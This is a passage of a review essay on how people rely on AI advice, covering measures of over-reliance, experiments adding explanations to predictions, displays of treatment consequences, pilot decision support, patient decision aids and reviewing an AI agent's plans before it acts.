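*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The ideal user's expected score is called the rational benchmark, and no one choosing between the same two answers can beat it on average. It shows how well people could have done with the information they had, which acceptance rates don't. The baseline is the score from always using the person's first answer or always using the AI's, whichever is higher.

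Suppose a doctor and an AI each classify 100 lesions as melanoma or harmless. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. On the 40 where they disagree, the AI is right 25 times and the doctor 15 times, so alone the AI scores 75 and the doctor 65. An ideal user who always knew which was right would score 90. The doctor follows the AI on 30 of the disagreements, and the AI is right on 20 of those. Her final score is 75.

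The doctor followed the AI 30 times, five more than she should have. An ideal user who also had to follow it 30 times would have scored 85, so over-reliance accounts for only five of the 15 points she lost. Guo and colleagues call these five points reliance loss and the other ten discrimination loss. She lost the ten by following the AI on the wrong cases, so telling her to trust it less would not recover them.

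Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. They found that most of the loss came from poor discrimination and very little from over-reliance, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was the reason explanations failed to help. Their main estimate assumes that the ideal user learns everything in the data, including chance patterns in the sample, which makes the loss look larger. A more cautious estimate supported the same conclusion.

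Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation that software computes from the case and the prediction can't improve an ideal user's decision. An ideal user who has both could work out the explanation, such as a heat map, herself. The proof assumes that she has all the information the AI used. If the AI had used a blood test that she hadn't seen, an explanation that mentioned the result could tell her something new.

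Explanations can therefore help because real people fail to use all the information in front of them. An ideal user would solve any maze instantly and gain nothing from a drawn path, while a real person saves a long search. To find out whether an explanation might help, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose three measurements:

- **Theoretic value** is how much an ideal user's score improves when she can see the details of each case instead of knowing only the overall odds.
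- **Human-complementary value** is how much of the useful information people's own decisions leave unused.
- **Behavioural value** is the change in people's scores when they receive the explanation.

They applied these measurements to earlier experiments. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people already used, and accuracy changed by two points at most. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly alone, heat maps raised accuracy by ten points and random highlighting raised it by seven. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so much of the benefit of real heat maps may also have come from persuading people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were.

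An explanation may help most when it covers information that the AI has and the person lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested an explanation that shows which parts of a case contribute information missing from people's own decisions. Combining it with a standard SHAP explanation improved joint performance more than SHAP alone did.

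Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reject the claim that an explanation must let people verify an answer. A warning that an AI is unreliable for a certain kind of patient doesn't let a doctor verify any diagnosis, but it could lead her to rely more on her own examination. This is a fair objection to verification as a strict requirement, but the two sides disagree less in practice, because Fok and Weld also accept that people can use knowledge of an AI's typical errors to decide which answers to scrutinise.

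### Could participants have known the right answer?

Judging reliance by outcomes can be unfair. Fok and Weld describe an AI that approves two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A researcher who judges by outcomes would call accepting the AI's advice appropriate in the first case and over-reliance in the second, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew.

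Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments don't give participants enough information to work out the best decision. They imagine a study in which people use an AI's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights, and lose 50 cents for each mistake. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence figure, but nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the figure means. Those who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions. The researchers in this example conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, but even an ideal participant couldn't have worked out when to follow the AI.

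Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021 to see how common the problem was. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that participants were uncertain about, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 studies gave participants enough information to find the best decision in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them.

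People outside the laboratory often lack this information too, but Hullman and colleagues argue that they have their own goals and background knowledge when making real decisions, so leaving the information out does not by itself make an experiment realistic. An experimenter who leaves out the odds is partly testing whether participants' guesses match the experimenter's data. Participants could learn the odds if they saw the right answer after each case, but Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of 74 studies provided such feedback in any condition.

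Randomised comparisons are valid despite this objection. If the group with explanations accepts more wrong answers, the explanations caused the difference. But researchers can't conclude from this that participants reasoned badly, or that people who knew the odds would respond in the same way.

### What the theories predict

Cognitive fit theory predicts that people solve problems better when the format of the information matches the task. Iris Vessey proposed it in 1991 to explain why studies comparing graphs with tables had reached conflicting results. She argued that graphs suit comparing trends and tables suit looking up exact values. Similarly, a drawn path fits a maze better than a list of turns, even though both give the same route. The content of an explanation can also fit the task badly. Miller points out that a doctor is trying to explain a patient's symptoms, whereas most AI explanations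 are about the AI's diagnosis, so the doctor has to translate reasons for the output into evidence about the illness.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Explanations improve discrimination in mazes and fact-finding, but rarely in diagnosis or forecasting | Large improvements where people can't check the answer |
| Cost-benefit | Over-reliance falls most when the task is hard, checking is easy and mistakes are costly | The same over-reliance whatever the effort or reward |
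| Ideal user | Explanations help where people leave useful information unused | Repeated improvements where people already use the information well |
| Cognitive fit | The same information helps more in a format that matches the task | Equal results from drawn and written paths |

Hullman and colleagues' objection suggests another test: give some participants the odds and the scoring rule, and see whether their reliance improves.

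A diagnosis experiment that varied both pay and explanations could help separate the first two theories. The cost-benefit account predicts that people paid more will examine cases more carefully and accept fewer wrong answers. If Fok and Weld are right, people who see heat maps with the prediction should still be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who see only the prediction.

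## Explaining the situation and showing the consequences of options

A recommendation to take a blood thinner is hard to check partly because it combines a forecast of the drug's effects with a judgement of how bad each outcome would be. A doctor can compare the forecast with trial results, but no trial can show how much a particular patient would mind a bleed. A display of the consequences of each option lets the patient make that judgement.

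### Separating forecasts from values

Suppose the 62-year-old man with atrial fibrillation sees these figures for people like him. They are illustrative.

| | Strokes | Major bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people without the drug | 10 | 1 |
| 100 people with the drug | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 6 fewer | 3 more |

If a bleed is *w* times as bad as a stroke, the total harm is 10 + *w* without the drug and 4 + 4*w* with it. The drug is therefore the better choice as long as he considers a bleed less than twice as bad as a stroke (*w* < 2). A man who watched his father live for years disabled by a stroke may find it easy to choose the drug. Someone who works on a fishing boat, hours from the nearest hospital, may consider one bleed worse than two strokes and decline it.

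Software that recommends an option can do the same sum. It gives each option *a* a score,

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*a*), *x*) × *U*(*y*),

where *x* is what the software knows about the patient, *P*(*y* | do(*a*), *x*) is the probability of outcome *y* if he takes option *a*, *U*(*y*) is how good or bad that outcome is, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The patient sees only which option scored higher. If he disagrees, he can't tell whether he is disputing the probabilities, which the software may know better than he does, or the values, on which he is the authority.

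Designers still make some value judgements when they build a consequence display, such as which outcomes to count and over how many years. For example, a display that shows only strokes and major bleeds leaves out bruises, blood tests and the worry of living with an untreated condition.

*From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed interactive charts for decision-making. Most showed the options and the criteria for comparing them, but few let users enter how much each criterion mattered to them. In the paper's example, a city planner is choosing between a new highway, which is cheaper and relieves more congestion, and better public transport, which does less damage to the environment. A chart can show these differences, but the choice also depends on how much the planner cares about each one. The paper also notes that decision-makers dislike charts that compress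 many criteria into a two-dimensional map, because they can no longer see how an option does on a single criterion.

### Forecasting what an action would do

To compare options, a person needs a causal forecast,

E[*Y* | do(*a*), *x*],

which is the average outcome *Y* if someone carried out option *a* for people with characteristics *x*. An ordinary prediction model estimates E[*Y* | *a*, *x*], the average outcome among similar people who happened to receive *a*. The two differ when the people who received *a* were unlike the others in some way that affects the outcome and is missing from *x*. If doctors mostly give a drug to the sickest patients, those patients may die more often than others even though the drug helps them.

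In the best-known example, researchers in the 1990s trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of these models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

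Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care and 15% die if they stay at home. A model trained on records in which they all went to intensive care will predict a 5% death rate. That prediction is accurate as long as the hospital keeps treating them that way, but a hospital that sent them home because of it would triple their death rate.

The researchers had also trained a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't see what other patterns of this kind it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that graphs each input's contribution, so that a doctor can find the asthma effect and remove it. They found that heart disease and chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because patients with these conditions also get faster care. Removing such effects makes the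 model safer to use, but the remaining predictions still aren't causal forecasts.

Explanations of the model's output have the same weakness. "The predicted risk would be higher if this patient didn't have asthma" is a correct counterfactual explanation of the pneumonia model's output, but it would badly mislead a doctor deciding where to treat her.

People who understand models well are sometimes the most reluctant to act on such explanations. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) gave business process analysts predictions about unfinished cases, with plots showing how each factor affected the predictions. Participants with machine-learning expertise found the plots easier to understand than the others did, but harder to use for decisions, because the plots mainly showed correlations and not causes. Participants also wanted to try "what-if"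 changes, but a tool that changes an input and reruns the same model can't supply the missing causal evidence.

### When an accurate forecast does harm

A model can make patients' outcomes worse and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

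The figures below are invented to show the effect, with 100 patients in each group.

| Policy | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | Total alive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks people. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the AUC rises, because withdrawing the treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

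Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on its predictions, and they prove that some self-fulfilling models are harmful. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In some of their simulations, the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

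A helpful model can appear to become less accurate. If doctors give a preventive drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, many of the predicted heart attacks won't happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted percentages match what happens both before and after doctors start using it, it was useless for treatment decisions, because using it to guide treatment left the outcomes unchanged. To tell whether a model is helping, a hospital therefore has to compare how patients fare with and without it, not just check its accuracy.

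Randomised trials are the most reliable source of causal forecasts. A designer can use records of untreated people to estimate a person's risk without treatment, then apply the relative reduction in risk that the trials found. This assumes the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Where no trial exists, researchers can use hospital records and adjust for the reasons doctors chose each treatment, provided the records include those reasons.

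### Absolute risk, relative risk and uncertainty

Correct figures can still mislead when they show only relative changes. In the blood-thinner example, the drug cuts strokes from 10 to 4 per 100, a relative reduction of 60% and an absolute reduction of 6 percentage points. It raises major bleeds from 1 to 4 per 100, a relative increase of 300% and an absolute increase of 3 points. The relative figures make the harm look five times as large as the benefit, although the drug prevents two strokes for every major bleed it causes.

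Relative figures also don't show how much the benefit depends on the person's starting risk. For someone with a stroke risk of 1 in 100, a 60% reduction prevents only 0.6 strokes per 100 people. If the drug still causes three extra bleeds per 100 people, he should take it only if he thinks a stroke is more than five times as bad as a bleed. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, found that people judged the same benefit to be larger and more persuasive when it was presented as a relative reduction.

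A display also has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the figures are right, nobody knows whether this man will be one of the ten who have a stroke. The figures are also estimates. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from four to eight fewer strokes and from two to five more bleeds. In the worst case, the drug prevents four strokes and causes five bleeds, so it is worth taking only if a bleed is less than 0.8 times as bad as a stroke. In the best case, the limit is 4 times as bad. A patient who considers a bleed half as bad as a stroke should take the drug anywhere in this range, so he can ignore the uncertainty in the estimates. The range does matter to a patient who considers them equally bad, because he would be better off without the drug in the worst case.

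### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Consequence displays suit decisions that people have time to consider. In a cockpit or a control room, the situation keeps changing, and people have to notice that a decision is needed. The engineer Mica Endsley called the understanding they need situation awareness, and in 1995 she divided it into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot may read the fuel gauge, realise that the aircraft has used more fuel than planned because of a headwind, and foresee that it will reach its destination without the required reserve.

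In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted these levels to AI in a model of transparency for agents, meaning software that plans or acts towards a goal. At the first level, the operator sees the agent's goal, current state and plan. The second level adds the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. This last level is close to a consequence display, but it covers only plans the agent has evaluated.

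Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a first-choice plan and an alternative. The first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intent. Each participant worked with the first level alone, with the first two levels and with all three.

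As the researchers added levels, participants got better at both accepting the agent's right choices and rejecting its wrong ones, with no increase in workload or response time. The task suited this kind of improvement because participants knew things that the agent didn't, so seeing its reasoning could show them what it had overlooked. Because each level included the earlier ones, we can't tell from the experiment how well people would have done with the expected outcomes but without the reasoning.

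In a later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir examined 17 experiments. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the transparency information into the main display.

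### Explaining a learned policy by its consequences

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy, which specifies an action for every situation the agent can meet. Feature attribution could show which inputs led to an action, but in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues argue that a non-expert mostly wants to know what the learned behaviour will lead to and whether the agent considers that good or bad.

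One method answers questions such as "why did you go around the park instead of through it?" It simulates both the agent's policy and one that follows the user's suggestion, then describes the differences in outcome using concepts the user knows. For example, it might report that the shorter route would probably leave the robot stuck behind a crowd. In a pilot survey, people tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, but the survey measured only what people liked. The explanations also depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

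Reporting only the differences keeps an explanation short but may make it harder to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete descriptions of a policy with contrastive ones, which described how it differed from a policy that participants could look up. The complete descriptions generally worked better than the contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Readers of a contrastive description also have to consult the other policy. This is a reason to show the full outcomes of each option side by side.

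### Continuous support for airline pilots

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) used a flight simulator to compare recommendations with support for situation awareness. When an emergency prevents a flight from reaching its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. They prepare for this throughout a normal flight by keeping track of nearby airports, so software can help them long before they have to decide.

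The study assigned 32 professional pilots to four versions of a tablet program, eight to each. Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway conditions, flying time and fuel left on arrival, so even the baseline showed the consequences of each option in a simple form.

| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Table of airports |
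| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with problems highlighted in the table |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | The same table, with highlights suited to the emergency |
| Both | Table with possible problems highlighted | Up to three recommended airports, with problems highlighted in the table |

A hand-tuned scoring formula stood in for an AI and chose the recommendations. Each pilot flew three scenarios alone while thinking aloud. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing.

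The groups made nearly the same choices in the first two scenarios. After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 31 chose Casablanca for the sick passenger. These were the program's top recommendations, but nearly all the pilots in the baseline group chose them too.

The trap in the third scenario was that the program recommended Hanover, the usual alternative to Hamburg, without accounting for the other aircraft that would be heading there. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the program used only the information in the table. The researchers counted it as over-reliance if a pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

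| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendations group did significantly worse than the baseline (*p* = 0.02). Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the program, but the evidence for this is weak, because a gap of at least six to four in that direction would appear about 30% of the time even if recommendations and continuous support were equally risky. The result is better evidence that recommendations did harm than that continuous support prevented it.

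Highlights could also bias pilots, since choosing what to highlight amounts to a small recommendation. The program marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. Pilots in the baseline group either noted the wet runway and dismissed it or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw it in red found the colour hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

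Continuous support didn't slow the pilots down. After the engine failure, pilots decided on average 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than with the baseline (though this difference could be chance, *p* = 0.066), 99 seconds sooner with continuous support and 119 seconds sooner with both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference could also be chance (*p* = 0.073). When Hamburg closed, there was no time pressure and the groups took about equally long.

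The pilots' comments as they worked suggest why the combination was fast. Many pilots with continuous support had already picked Casablanca in case they needed to land urgently. Six of the eight pilots who had both continuous support and recommendations used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Those who had only recommendations tended to start from the program's first choice and look for problems with it. Preparing helped less when events interrupted it. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine while the aircraft flew on, and those who had prepared for an urgent landing found their plans of little use when Hamburg closed.

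In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was getting a quick overview of a lot of information. All of them accepted the highlights in principle, while 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. Seventeen asked what the figures included, for example whether the flying time covered the approach. Only three asked why the program had recommended a particular airport. The pilots mostly wanted to understand the information about their situation, whereas researchers usually test explanations of AI output.

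The simulation differed from a real cockpit, where two pilots decide together and have more tools. The study can't give a precise estimate of over-reliance because it had eight pilots per group and only one scenario in which the program was wrong.

### Trials of patient decision aids

Medicine has far more evidence on consequence displays. The 2024 Cochrane review of patient decision aids, most of which don't use AI, covers 209 randomised trials on 71 different decisions, with 107,698 participants. The trials mostly compared an aid with usual care.

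| Outcome | Result with a decision aid |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely |
| Regret about the decision | No difference |
| Length of the consultation | 1.5 minutes longer if used during it, no clear difference if used beforehand |

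The reviewers had high certainty in the findings on knowledge and risk. They had moderate certainty in the finding on values, which rests on 21 trials and comes closest to measuring decision quality. The reviewers found no effect on regret, but this doesn't count against the aids, since a good decision can still turn out badly.

These trials can't show how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts, because usual care may also lack the other parts of an aid, such as help with values. Most aids give average figures, either for all readers or for a few broad groups. An AI could tailor the forecast to the individual, but the review doesn't establish that this would improve the choice.

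Jayakumar and colleagues tested a decision aid in a 2021 randomised trial, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*. The 129 participants had severe knee osteoarthritis and were considering a knee replacement. Sixty received educational material. The other 69 used the aid, which combined education with an exercise on their preferences and a machine-learning forecast of how surgery would affect each of them.

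Patients who used the aid scored 20 percentage points higher on a standard questionnaire about decision quality than patients who didn't. They also rated the consultation as more collaborative and were more satisfied. Four to six months later, their knee function had improved by 4.9 points more on a 100-point scale. The aid didn't significantly change the length of the consultation or the share of patients who had a knee replacement (23% with the aid, 12% without).

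Treatment matched preference for 84% of patients with the aid and 73% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a trial of this size. The aid clearly improved the questionnaire score, but it is uncertain whether more patients received the treatment they wanted. The trial also can't isolate the AI's effect, because the comparison group had neither the personal forecast nor the preference exercise. A third group using the same aid with average figures would have shown what the personal forecast added.

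### Agents that show a plan before acting

An AI agent built on a large language model can carry out a task, such as booking a flight, as well as advise on it. A person can keep control by reviewing the agent's plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than those of 2026. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

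Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. Three tasks came with good plans and three with flawed ones. In one flawed plan, the agent had put two currency exchanges into a single step. It could carry out only one action per step, so one exchange never happened.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The two groups that couldn't edit plans trusted an average of 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so seeing the plans didn't help them tell the two apart. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant said the plans "look nice".

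A plan is also a poor guide to what will happen. When the agent worked without help, its flawed plan for paying a credit card bill led to the right result 78% of the time, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. Its plan for a trip to Japan was rated perfect but succeeded only 6% of the time, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't meet the request. Participants saw the agent's planned steps but no forecast of the results.

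Editing the plan had mixed effects. It raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made all three good plans worse on average. People who could edit the plan for setting an alarm ended up with the right alarm less often. Approving each action helped more where the agent went wrong during execution, and raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from about 5% to 22%. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when participants could not intervene and 56% when they could edit the plan and correct the actions, which was not a significant difference. Participants who were more involved reported a heavier workload and less confidence.

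Users want to see some actions before an agent takes them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. Nearly all were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first, but the same students didn't want to be interrupted during a file search. The paper recommends a preview and a request for confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to others. This is evidence of what users want, but it doesn't establish whether they would notice a mistake in the email.

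Helping people find an agent's mistakes has proved difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. Participants overlooked small but important errors in the usual long list of steps. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

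Participants in that research reviewed work the agent had already done. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues for involving people while the agent is working. Its agent, PISTA, breaks a spreadsheet task into actions that users can inspect and change one at a time. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, the 16 participants caught errors that the researchers believe a final review would have missed, and felt the result was partly their own. This approach resembles the step-by-step approval that helped with the trip to Japan, and it requires users to pay attention throughout.

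*Foresee* (2026) comes closer to a consequence display because it previews results as well as steps. When a person painting, playing a game or mixing a cocktail can proceed by either of two methods, they see generated previews of what each would lead to and pick one. The 24-person study compares this with ordinary guidance and with generated videos of the next action. The two methods in each choice lead to the same final goal, so the study tests whether previews help people carry out and understand a task. It does not test choices between outcomes that people value differently.

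## Experiments that add explanations to AI predictions

Most experiments on AI explanations test whether giving people reasons for a prediction improves their decisions. They don't show people what each option would lead to. The participants are usually members of the public who work through one or two dozen cases online for a few dollars.

### Seeing inside a simple model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Most had help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some could see those numbers, while the rest saw only the predicted price. The model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) for some people and eight for others. It predicted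 the same prices in every version, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented it.

Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked guessed most accurately. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected these errors less than people who couldn't.

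The result held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. In a later experiment, they flagged the unusual apartments with a note, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Participants who could see the model had also been better at catching the errors when they made their own estimate before seeing it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers overloaded people, who then missed what was strange about the apartment.

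### An AI about as accurate as the person

Researchers had often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in those studies the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its predictions. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could improve a great deal just by agreeing with it more.

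Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT.

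In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's confidence figure. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting evidence for both verdicts pushed people towards wrong answers less than highlighting evidence for only one. When only the praise was highlighted, a reader could stop at a positive first sentence and miss a negative ending. Bansal and colleagues then showed evidence for both verdicts only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

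The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues were more hopeful, since explanations did reduce over-reliance in the hardest mazes.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a prediction with a paragraph of argument instead of highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how persuasive the argument is meant to be. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, using facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether people earned more than $108,000 a year.

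All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right for just over two-thirds of the students and about three-quarters of the incomes. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one that GPT-4o had written under instructions to use propaganda and logical fallacies. One propaganda explanation argued that a student would pass and called any other view "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential".

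Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect (*p* < 0.09). Reliance declined with the propaganda, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

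An exploratory breakdown suggests that the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy because explanations made participants accept more wrong predictions, and this increase was at least as large as the one for right predictions. Participants didn't learn to avoid this during the experiment, although they saw the correct answer after every case. The explanations also made them much slower to decide, even though timing started only once the full text was on the screen.

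GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that measures of persuasive language followed a similar pattern. They therefore expect similar results from newer models but haven't tested the new texts on people.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows in more detail which answers people accept. In this preregistered experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only this verdict. A second group also saw a written explanation, a third also saw the separate verdicts that GPT-5.1 had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and a fourth saw both additions.

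| Shown with the main verdict | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on average, because people accepted the AI's correct verdicts more often. Every group still did worse than GPT-5.1 would have done alone. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the basic verdict helped.

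Seeing the separate verdicts made people accept more of GPT-5.1's answers, right or wrong, but only when the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, people overrode 25% of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the main verdict. Agreement didn't make a verdict more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that GPT-5.1 was right equally often whether its two verdicts agreed or not. The two verdicts could also share mistakes because they came from the same model, but participants seem to have treated them as independent.

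An explanation may also have opposing effects on whether people accept an AI's wrong answers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced its answer. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this was associated with fewer people abandoning a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. But people who saw the AI as transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more of these mistakes. The study randomised the explanations but not people's beliefs, so it can't establish that the beliefs caused the mistakes.

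### Law school questions and picture puzzles

The most favourable result comes from a small study. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten hard LSAT questions, each with four possible answers. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. The students saw its answers and earned 10 shekels for each question they got right.

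| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

"Corrected" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. With four options, students could also reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so they may have accepted a smaller share of the AI's wrong answers than the table suggests.

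Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat ChatGPT-5's own score of 60%, though they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't establish that students and ChatGPT-5 together do better than either alone.

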